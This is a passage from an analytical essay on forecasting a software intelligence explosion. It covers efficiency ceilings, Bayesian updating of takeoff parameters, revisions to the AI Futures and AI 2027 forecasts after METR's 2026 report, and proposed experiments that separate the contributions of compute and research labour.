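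Another objection is that counting only a lifetime of learning leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its structure and learning methods before birth. This omission matters more for how hard equivalent software would be to find than for whether it could exist. Forethought estimates that the genome contains at most about a billion bits, so the inherited part of the design is not impossibly large.

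The second step is much weaker. Its largest factor comes from the rule that a language model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter, an adjustable number in the network. Forethought counts the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assumes it receives one data point a second, or about 10^9 over 30 years. By that rule, the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller network with more data could match it with about 30,000 times less training compute. Forethought warns that the rule may not apply to brains. The figure of one data point a second is also arbitrary, since a second of vision contains much more information than a token. Without this factor, the product of the gains would range from about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude instead of 4 to 14.

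A more basic problem is that the gains may not combine. Current AI systems already get far more data per parameter than the brain does. They also reuse the same parameters in different parts of the network and update all of it at once, which Forethought says brains cannot do. Yet the first step of the estimate puts an AI system well behind human learning. The estimate therefore assumes that future software can keep all these advantages and also acquire whatever makes the brain so efficient. That might be impossible if, for example, people learn from little data because they have so many synapses per piece of data.

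Better coordination doesn't obviously belong on the list either. It helps a team of copies achieve more together, which is different from reducing the compute needed to train one copy.

Combining the ranges also takes judgement. The total would be only 6 orders of magnitude if the first gap and all seven gains were at their low ends. If the eight errors were independent and each range covered 90% of the probability, the total would run from about 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, before any correction for double counting. Independence is doubtful, however, because several gains depend on the same comparison between brains and AI systems. The wider range is more sensible, but it comes from Forethought's judgement and has no statistical confidence level.

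Past efficiency gains are only a loose check on the estimated ceiling. Forethought acknowledges that its range exceeds any gain in training efficiency seen so far, and cites a 100-fold improvement for GPT-2 over three years. The 22,000-fold gain estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023 is a little over 4 orders of magnitude, and much of it probably depended on larger training runs. These figures also measure reductions in the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of capability, whereas Forethought's ceiling concerns how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. The two limits need not be the same.

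Progress could also stop well below the ceiling. According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. They could be right even if the ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude away, for instance if research runs short of compute first.

The guess about the ceiling also affects Forethought's estimate of r. Forethought lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 because it expects software to advance by 3 orders of magnitude by 2030, out of about 10 remaining before the ceiling. The same calculation would give an r of 0.85 if 6 remained and about 1.4 if 16 remained. Any prediction about whether progress will accelerate that uses this estimate therefore depends on that guess too.

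### Ceilings on single components

Engineers can calculate some ceilings before progress gets near them. If a *kernel*, a small program for one kind of calculation, already runs at half its chip's peak speed, it can at most double in speed. This is about as firm as a bound on software gets, but it applies only to that calculation on that chip. A new algorithm that needs a tenth of the arithmetic could still make the whole system faster.

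Low ceilings on some components can slow everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each of the two processes uses half the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only the second. Making the second process 10 times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it 100 times as efficient raises it 1.98-fold. Overall efficiency can never more than double, even if the second process's efficiency, A₂, has no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI systems can also improve the first process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new networks.

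Growth spurts also make a slowdown in overall efficiency harder to interpret. One component may have reached its limit while others could still improve by orders of magnitude, and growth could pick up again when research shifts to them.

Adding up the limits of individual components cannot give an overall limit for AI software, because researchers keep finding new things to improve. The January 2026 post gives the example of an extra stage of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. An engineer who listed every component of a language model in 2020 and calculated each one's limit correctly would have missed that stage. Some overall limit exists, since Forethought is surely right that no program could make a basic calculator think like a top human expert, but that argument doesn't quantify it.

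## How should the available evidence change a forecast?

Forecasters must publish before software approaches its ceiling and before anyone has measured λ and σ. They start from ranges of guesses and narrow them with whatever evidence they have. They can use Bayes' rule to do this and to see which guesses the evidence does not change.

### The rule, and where it changes nothing

Bayesian updating combines two sets of probabilities. The prior is how likely a forecaster thinks each value of a parameter is before looking at the data. The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be if that value were right. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is what the forecaster should believe afterwards. For two rival values the rescaling cancels out:

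posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the first value divided by its probability under the second.

The low-λ and high-λ worlds both have an r of 1.5 and differ only in the sizes of λ and β. They produce exactly the same record of steady growth, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A forecaster who starts out thinking the low-λ world is three times as likely should therefore keep those three-to-one odds after seeing the record. A colleague who started with the opposite odds would also keep them, so sharing all their data would not bring the two closer to agreement.

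The same thing happens with continuous ranges. If the data depend on λ and β only through their ratio r, then

p(λ, r | data) ∝ p(data | r) · p(r) · p(λ | r)

The data can make the forecaster much surer of r, but they don't change the probability of each λ for a given r.

The forecaster's overall belief about λ may still change. Suppose the forecaster assumes that r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.5, and that λ has a 70% chance of being high if r is 1.5 but only a 30% chance if r is 0.8. Before any data, the chance of a high λ is 50%. If the data then prove that r is 1.5, it rises to 70%. The whole rise comes from the assumed link between the two parameters, since the data contained no separate information about λ.

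### What one forecast assumes

Forethought gives an explicit range for every input to its forecast of how fast and large a software intelligence explosion would be. The simulated takeoff begins when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI workers that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
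| r, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Percentage rise in the pace from 1% more parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The only other input is the distance to the ceiling. Drawing all four inputs at random gives Forethought's estimates, before rounding, of a 57% chance of compressing three years of AI progress into one year and an 18% chance of compressing ten years into one. For compression into four months, the chances are 41% and 12%. "Progress" here means combined progress from software and compute. Forethought attributes half of it to software, so getting three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements at the old pace.

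Forethought estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts into a tenfold speed-up for software. When the same people estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28-fold. Other researchers guessed how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down, and that led to an estimate of 21-fold. The Cobb–Douglas formula, with λ at 0.6 and half the weight on labour, gives

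30^0.5 × 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 15

The first factor accounts for faster thinking and the second for more workers, who partly duplicate one another's work. Forethought chose a median of 8 to be conservative, because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

Nobody has observed a laboratory whose research labour suddenly rose 900-fold, so these figures rest on opinion and on assumed values of λ and σ. In Forethought's model, doubling the initial speed-up halves the time needed to reach any given level of software. Even a forecaster who knew the other three inputs exactly would therefore be uncertain about that time by a factor of 16.

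The range for r is based on more data. Forethought started from 1.4, an estimate based on computer vision. It raised this to 2.8 because better software also makes AI systems more capable, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the estimate to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would reach no new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements will be harder to find by 2030. The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Accepting only the upward ones would give 4, and accepting only the downward ones would give about 0.4. The gap between these two values is roughly as wide as the whole range.

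The shape of a prior matters as well as its width. Forethought spreads the probability for r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which makes r greater than 1 in 58% of draws. Values outside that range get zero probability, and under Bayes's rule no data can raise it. A prior with thin tails beyond the range would be safer, since Erdil and colleagues' interval for logic solvers reaches 6.9.

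### A worked update

Purely as an illustration, if we treat 0.4 to 3.6 as a 90% interval for r and assume that ln r follows a normal distribution, then ln r has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.67, and the probability that r is above 1 is 61%.

Now add Tadepalli's estimate from the efficiency of running language models, which was 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. On the same scale, its mean is 0.07 and its standard deviation 0.44. Suppose for the moment that it is independent of the prior and measures the same quantity. For two bell curves, the precisions (one divided by the variance) simply add up, and the new mean is an average weighted by precision:

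precision = 1/0.67² + 1/0.44² ≈ 2.2 + 5.2 = 7.4

standard deviation = 1/√7.4 ≈ 0.37

mean = (2.2 × 0.18 + 5.2 × 0.07)/7.4 ≈ 0.10

| | Median r | Standard deviation of ln r | 90% interval | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.40–3.60 | 61% |
| New estimate alone | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.52–2.20 | 56% |
| Posterior | 1.11 | 0.37 | 0.61–2.03 | 61% |

The forecaster has learned a good deal, because the top of the range has fallen from 3.6 to about 2, although the chance that progress accelerates is still 61%. The narrower range alone would have raised that chance, but the centre of the range also moved closer to 1, which offset the increase.

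If r really is 1.2, showing with 95% probability that it is above 1 would take about sixteen times as much independent data as Tadepalli's estimate used. For a new estimate of exactly 1.2 to put 95% of the probability above 1 on its own, its standard deviation could be at most 0.18/1.645, or 0.11. That is a quarter of the standard deviation of Tadepalli's estimate, and random errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

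Nobody has sixteen independent records of AI research, and averaging would not remove errors that all the records share. If every estimate used the same faulty measure of research staff, and this left an uncertainty of 0.2 in ln r, even unlimited data would give at most 82% confidence that r is above 1.

The two sources in the example are not really independent, since both draw on the same image-classification data. They also don't measure quite the same thing. Forethought defines r with compute held fixed, and its median of 1.2 is λ/β = 2.4 multiplied by a weight of one half on labour. Tadepalli's estimate leaves out experimental compute. If labour and experimental compute had grown at the same rate, halving his estimate would make the two comparable. This assumption lowers the posterior chance that r is above 1 from 61% to 15%, a far larger change than the data made.

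### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has many more inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in that model.

The model divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI systems take over coding. The forecasters extend METR's trend in time horizons, adjusting for expected changes in compute and staff and for the help AI gives, until the horizon is long enough for an "automated coder" that could replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI systems acquire research taste, ending with a "superhuman AI researcher" whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, so human researchers are no longer needed. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

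The same equations apply throughout. Research effort is roughly the number of experiments a laboratory can run (the forecasters' "experiment throughput") multiplied by the value of each one, which depends on research taste. Throughput depends on coding labour and experimental compute, so automated coding helps less and less as compute becomes the scarce input.

To forecast how AI research taste would improve, the forecasters needed to know how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, and how quickly AI systems gain taste as effective training compute grows. They estimated the speed from how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures. Nobody had yet measured that speed for research taste itself.

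Some inputs are data, such as the record of time horizons and past growth in compute and staff. Others are judgements, which the forecasters describe as intuitive guesses. They had to judge what time horizon an automated coder would need, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. They also had to judge whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially even without help from AI.

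The forecasters calculated whether better taste alone could sustain acceleration. They used a ratio, b, which is the time AI's boost to research takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, progress speeds up. The median b was 1.2, so each doubling took 20% longer than the last. It was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, from April 2025, was simpler and more aggressive. The forecasters listed milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, guessed how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI, and then shortened these times by how much they expected AI to speed up the work. They held compute constant. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. They inferred r from their guess about the first step, so it was not independent evidence.

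The December model includes growth in compute, which makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less common. A takeoff as fast as the older forecast's median still had a 38% probability. Most of the change towards slower takeoff came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems gain research taste.

With Eli Lifland's median parameters in both models, the new model also moved the expected arrival of a superhuman coder from early 2027 to late 2031. About three of the five years came from changes to the equations. The older model left out experimental compute and overestimated how much early AI systems would help. It also implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, which is equivalent to setting β to zero, and the forecasters had not noticed this. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and updated parameter values added another.

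### Do the equations make guesses look like evidence?

Critics of the *AI 2027* timelines model objected that a modeler who chooses the curve and sets many of its parameters by hand can produce a trend to fit almost any story. A formal model with simulations and percentiles can then make those choices look like findings.

The forecasters replied that people have to plan for the future somehow, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available. Writing the assumptions down lets readers see them and substitute their own. They also favoured adjusting the model's output by intuition, and did so openly. Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy.

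The β mistake partly supports the reply, because people can find an error like that much more easily in published equations than in a general impression of where AI is heading. But finding it did not obviously improve the forecast. The corrected model moved the group's dates years later, and within eleven months new evidence had brought them forward again to 2027.

Forecasters would answer much of the objection by publishing each parameter's prior next to its posterior. If the two distributions for λ are the same, readers can see that the data contributed nothing to the estimate. If they differ, the forecasters should explain whether the change came from data on λ or only from an assumed correlation with something they could measure.

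### How the forecast moved in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, they calculated, the takeoff that the scenario placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. This calculation stretches the takeoff by the same proportion as the years before it. But data from before full automation tested only the scenario's early predictions, not its value of r, so the stretched takeoff still rests mostly on the prior.

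In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of dating this milestone, because nobody knew what time horizon it required. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other used coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. In the simple version of the uplift method, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20, so the remaining time was

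5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. If current uplift had been only 1.2, it would have taken 33 months.

Each author assigned weights to the three methods, which gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the agreement is only about when coding becomes automated, and all three dates feed into the same equations for what happens afterwards.

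A bigger revision followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive of their distributions.

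They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. This approximates a Bayesian update, with the original simulations as the prior and the remaining ones as the posterior. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later. They combined this with simpler extrapolations and their own judgement to forecast 2027.

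Filtering for one value treats that value as if it were exact, but METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose 4% of simulations contain a large AI-driven speed-up. If METR's estimate was ten times as likely in those simulations as in the others, their probability rises to

(4 × 10)/(4 × 10 + 96) ≈ 29%

If it was a hundred times as likely, their probability rises to 81%. The report therefore justifies a large update under either assumption, but its size depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same estimate in a world with less acceleration from AI.

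Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, expects that Anthropic's experimental compute grew faster than its trend, because a laboratory has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. If compute did grow faster, some of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI labour came from compute, and the report is less surprising under the slower simulations.

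How much forecasters should update also depends on what they already believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace, and argues that many of November's updates were months overdue. His complaint follows from Bayes's rule, because forecasters who fully expected a report like METR's had already included it in their probabilities. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

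An earlier arrival date also changes the takeoff forecast, because the model links the two. Among the December 2025 simulations that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a b below the value in the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and partly because the forecasters assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste. Kokotajlo was unsure about the overall link, and suggested that a later takeoff might be faster because more compute would have accumulated by then.

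### Dividing up a surprise

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who co-wrote Forethought's forecast, considers what the METR report implies about takeoff. He splits the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. He now considers the first link much stronger than before, the second slightly stronger and the third a bit stronger. He also considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

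One observation of faster progress constrains only the combined strength of the three links, so how a forecaster divides the surprise among them depends on the prior. Suppose a forecaster expected progress to be 1.2 times as fast as in the past and learns that it is twice as fast. The surprise is ln(2/1.2), or about 0.51. If the links' strengths add on a logarithmic scale and their priors are independent and normally distributed, the forecaster should divide the surprise among the links in proportion to their prior variances.

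A forecaster who is confident about the second link, and whose standard deviation for the first is twice that for the third, would attribute four fifths of the surprise (0.41 log points) to the first link and 0.10 to the third. Another who is also confident about the second link, but equally unsure about the other two, would attribute 0.26 to each. Both would fully explain the observed speed-up, but they would make different predictions for a fully automated laboratory. Davidson makes the same point: anyone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up.

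### When the equations may be wrong

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values, and that he expected little evidence on takeoff speed in the following year. His claim about modeling disputes has held up better than his prediction. The METR report was important evidence, but people have drawn different conclusions from it because they had different models of what comes next.

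Forecasters can also apply Bayes's rule to whole models. They give each model a prior weight, raise or lower it according to how probable the model made the data, and then average the models' predictions using the updated weights. If two models made the data equally probable, their relative weights stay the same.

Tadepalli gives an example of evidence that does little to resolve such a dispute. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but they think the bottleneck comes later, for instance in collecting data from fields outside AI. A report of rapid automation inside an AI company is about as likely whether they are right or wrong about that bottleneck, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

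A surprising result can also suggest that the model is wrong, and filtering simulations from a single model cannot account for that. Suppose a forecaster had given 90% of the weight to a model in which November's result had a 4% chance and 10% to an alternative in which it had a 20% chance. After the result, the alternative's weight would rise to about 36%. Lifland and colleagues considered changing the equations as well as the parameters, but could not reach strong conclusions about where their model had gone wrong.

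Agreement between models should increase confidence in a forecast only if the models could easily have disagreed. METR published its simpler model, with 8 parameters, partly because the AI Futures Model was complex. METR's model extends existing trends in compute and algorithmic progress. It gave a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research, and in most simulations research output rose by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. It does not assume fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the fastest scenarios in the larger model. This is useful evidence that very powerful AI does not depend on those two assumptions. But both models rely on similar trends, so a change in those trends could make both wrong.

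The debate over compute bottlenecks is an example of how averaging affects a forecast. Davidson argues that the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He thinks it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. The table illustrates this argument with invented numbers.

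| View of compute | Prior weight | Chance of the observed speed-up | Posterior weight | Chance of lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra labour barely helps | 20% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Progress has a cap several times above today's pace | 40% | 40% | 48.5% | 20% |
| Compute is no serious obstacle | 40% | 40% | 48.5% | 80% |

The averaged chance of lasting acceleration rises from 40% to about 48%. The evidence has nearly eliminated one view, but the other two are still equally likely. Even if more observations of the same kind eliminated that view completely, the average would only reach 50%. To distinguish between the two remaining views, a forecaster needs an observation for which they imply different results, such as how a laboratory's progress changes when its research labour grows many times over while its compute stays the same.

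## Which experiments could supply what the records lack?

Laboratories bought more chips and hired more researchers in the same years, often with the same investors' money, so we cannot tell from their accounts what either purchase would have achieved alone. This is why Whitfill and Wu could interpret the same records as showing either easy substitution between chips and researchers or none. An experimenter can change one input while holding the other fixed. If the experimenter gives extra compute to randomly chosen research teams, those teams are no more likely than the rest to have better ideas or luckier timing, so a lasting difference between two large groups of teams must come from the compute.

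In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial that would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise research labour as well. Both designs target σ. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their version would be expensive, but list field experiments inside frontier laboratories as future work. As cheaper substitutes, they suggest running the trial with AI systems instead of human researchers, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

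### How large a change an informative trial needs

The survey would cost almost nothing, but it helps only if different values of σ imply noticeably different answers. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the CES formula gives these levels of research effort relative to today:

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour (A) | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Twice the compute (B) | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
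| Twice of both (C) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the labour | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| Ten times the compute | 2.50 | 4.64 | 5.96 |
| Ten times both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To answer question A usefully, a manager would have to tell a 20% gain from a 26% gain. Managers see progress rather than research effort, which shrinks the differences further. If λ is 0.5, the pace of progress rises by 10%, 12% or 14%, and nobody can tell those apart by intuition.

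Question C is more useful, because doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. A manager who expects 41% faster progress from doubling both implies a λ of 0.5. The three answers together also test σ without requiring λ or the compute share. If σ is 1, answer A multiplied by answer B equals answer C. If σ is below 1, the product is smaller than answer C, because increasing one input helps less when the other stays fixed. For doublings, the products are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 for σ below, equal to and above 1, compared with 2 for answer C, so the test would still need very precise answers. For tenfold changes, the products are 3.6, 10 and 17.6, compared with 10, so rough answers would be enough.

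No manager has run a department with ten times the researchers on the same chips, so managers asked about that case could only guess. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* is the nearest precedent. Its interviewers described a future with advanced AI to AI researchers and asked how quickly they would then make three, ten and thirty years' worth of ordinary progress. Answers may also depend on who is asked. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers who use more compute worry more about lacking it. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey with more than 500 respondents, researchers were overall more concerned about talent and data than about compute.

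The same arithmetic applies to real trials. Suppose equally equipped teams differ in their results by a factor of about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale). To separate a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 by two standard errors, a trial that doubled labour would need about 840 teams in each group, while one that raised it tenfold would need 12. Distinguishing 0.83 from 1, the range that Forethought considers most likely, would take about 160 teams per group with a tenfold rise and 12 with a hundredfold rise. These figures assume that research effort can be observed directly. If the trial measures the pace of progress instead, and λ is 0.5, it would need four times as many teams in each case.

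A useful trial has to change the ratio of labour to compute at least tenfold, and preferably a hundredfold. No laboratory can hire on that scale for a trial, but one could cut some teams' compute instead. Under the CES formula, a team with a tenth of its compute gets exactly a tenth of the research effort it would get with ten times the labour and full compute, so the trial would distinguish between values of σ just as well. The laboratory would lose the work those teams would otherwise have done.

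The other way to get a large change is to use AI labour. In *TasteVal*, an average run by the best AI researcher cost $282, including the rented chip, and a run by a human expert cost $9,123. At those rates, twelve runs with ten times the usual labour would cost about $34,000 with AI researchers and over $1 million with human experts.

### Trials with AI researchers

*TasteVal* already contains a small trial of this kind. An AI system designs experiments, a separate coding agent carries them out, and each run gets at most 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Thinking does not count against the 40 hours, so labour can vary while compute stays fixed. The experimenters ran one model, Opus 5.0, at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the model had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict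 results, list conditions for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely.

The model needed less compute at each higher setting. At the fourth setting, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its ordinary maximum, so it could reach the same scores with about 28% less chip time, though total cost rose by 53%. This is closer to a direct measurement of thinking replacing compute than any laboratory's accounts provide. However, the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have achieved nothing. Six tasks were too few to show whether such a small change in labour had an effect.

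Researchers who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. *TasteVal* also tested how well AI systems make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. AI systems have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the error that noise makes unavoidable. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

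*AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of AI agents run long series of experiments, provides a case where compute grew and labour did not. Each experiment finished 1.52 times as fast with two chips as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. The agents' reasoning took as long as before. If the rest of the work divides perfectly among the chips, reasoning made up roughly 30% of the original time, so adding chips could speed up the experiments at most three- or fourfold. These figures measure the time per experiment rather than the rate of discovery, which matters more to a laboratory.

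Trials that add many AI researchers must also account for λ. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared three ways to use a given number of agents: working alone with only the best result kept, forming one big team, or splitting into several teams. Several teams beat both alternatives, and their lead over lone agents grew with the budget. The evidence on large teams is thin, since teams of more than ten ran on only four tasks, with one to five runs per size. Still, the results suggest that λ depends on how the researchers are organised. A trial in which a hundred agents work separately could badly underestimate what they would achieve if better organised.

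*AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of different numbers of agents over different running times. The formula allows only diminishing returns to both, so the paper's finding that returns diminish is poor evidence that they do. The formula may still predict well how an untried combination of agents and hours would perform.

### Is AI labour a fair substitute?

METR (2026) compared people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Using interviews and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record, METR estimated that human contributors spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% reduction in training time. It then gave six AI models five days and up to $10,000 each to cover the cost of running the model and its GPU time. The best two found improvements of about 1.5% and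 1%. METR estimates that they achieved more than people would have for the same money up to budgets of about $3,300 and $2,300 respectively, and less beyond them.

The agents and the human researchers used very different mixes of inputs. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Two leading human contributors had spent only $3,000–4,000 each on chips for 25 records between them, while six of those records alone took about 140 hours of work, worth $21,000. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. Compute would therefore seem to dominate this kind of research if its share were estimated from the agents, but hardly to matter if it were estimated from the people. METR thinks its set-up was partly responsible for the difference, because it gave each agent continuous access to 32 chips.

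Other agents also waste compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight leading models on a simulated chip that replays the timing and results of recorded training runs, which made hundreds of trials possible without real hardware. Only 52% of the chip time went to work needed for the answer. A constant rate of waste would barely bias an estimate of σ, because it would shrink every team's useful compute in the same proportion. The bias is worse if the wasted share grows with the supply. A team that was wasting half its chips may produce just as much after losing that half, and the trial would then make labour look like an excellent substitute for compute.

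AI agents may also be good at only some kinds of research. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports on a preprint from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions in which agents did badly once the assignment was open-ended. In *TasteVal*, none of 540 AI submissions contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so such short tasks probably leave out the rarer, more original work that matters most over several years.

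### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Ho and Whitfill's second proposal is to find improvements in small training runs and check whether they still work in large ones. The results would show whether near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, have been a popular test case. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared eleven of them and found that the best alternatives to AdamW, a standard choice, lost most of their advantage as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Many of the larger gains in earlier papers came from poorly chosen settings for the methods being compared. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that one family of optimizers can keep its advantage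 if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. When an optimizer's advantage shrinks with scale, the cause may therefore be either the optimizer itself or a mistake in how it was tested.

The length of training also matters. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) cites a comparison in which an optimizer called Muon led in shorter runs but fell behind two others in longer ones.

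Muon is also the best-known success of small-scale research. A contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun introduced it there, and according to an April note from METR (2026), developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* counts transfers like this as strong evidence that research needs little compute. However, one famous success does not show how often small-scale findings transfer. To measure that, someone would have to list a set of findings in advance and test every one at large scale, including those nobody expects to work.

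Ho and Whitfill concede that a test at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. METR adds that the value of a change to a leading model's main training run may become visible only after millions of dollars of training. Outsiders can test whether gains fade between small and medium models and extrapolate to frontier scale, but only frontier laboratories can check the extrapolation.

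### Separating data from algorithms

Ho and Whitfill's third proposal would test how much of the measured growth in software efficiency, which is used to estimate r, came from better data and how much from better algorithms. In principle, researchers could do this simply by changing the data while keeping the algorithm fixed, then changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed. If better data caused most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

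Developers already run versions of this experiment for their own purposes. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes training runs by Nvidia with the same budget and three different datasets. The average score across ten tests was 60.1 with the best dataset and 53.2 with the worst. That gap is larger than the gain from the new architectural component the paper is about, so all 64 of its own models use a single dataset.

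*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model with 80 billion parameters whose developers started from an existing design and made changes one at a time. They replaced the training data, then the architecture and finally the training settings, and tested the model after each step. The new data improved all 13 reported scores.

Neither result can be used directly to estimate r, because both are measured in test scores and r requires the equivalent saving in compute. The order of the steps can also matter, because Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements can yield less in combination than their separate effects would predict. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs instead of four. A large role for data would rule out much less if automated researchers were good at making better data.

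### Experiments that nobody designed

Some researchers have few chips for reasons unrelated to their ability, so they resemble the low-compute group in a trial. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* would count it as strong evidence that compute is not a tight limit if academic groups with a few chips, or Chinese laboratories under effective export restrictions, kept making major contributions. It gives medium weight to evidence of high returns to labour from laboratories that make up for a shortage of compute with talent, as Anthropic did for some years.

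But these groups don't work in isolation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists several ways knowledge reaches laboratories with less compute. Researchers gossip or change jobs, and outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make others try it. A laboratory that borrows the results of someone else's expensive experiments appears to have replaced compute with labour, so an estimate of σ from its record will be too high.

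Academic successes have a different weakness as evidence, because the leading laboratories may have made the same discoveries earlier and kept them secret. In that case, the academics added nothing to the frontier. Groups with few chips also choose problems that need few chips, so their successes show that such problems exist but not what share of AI research they make up.

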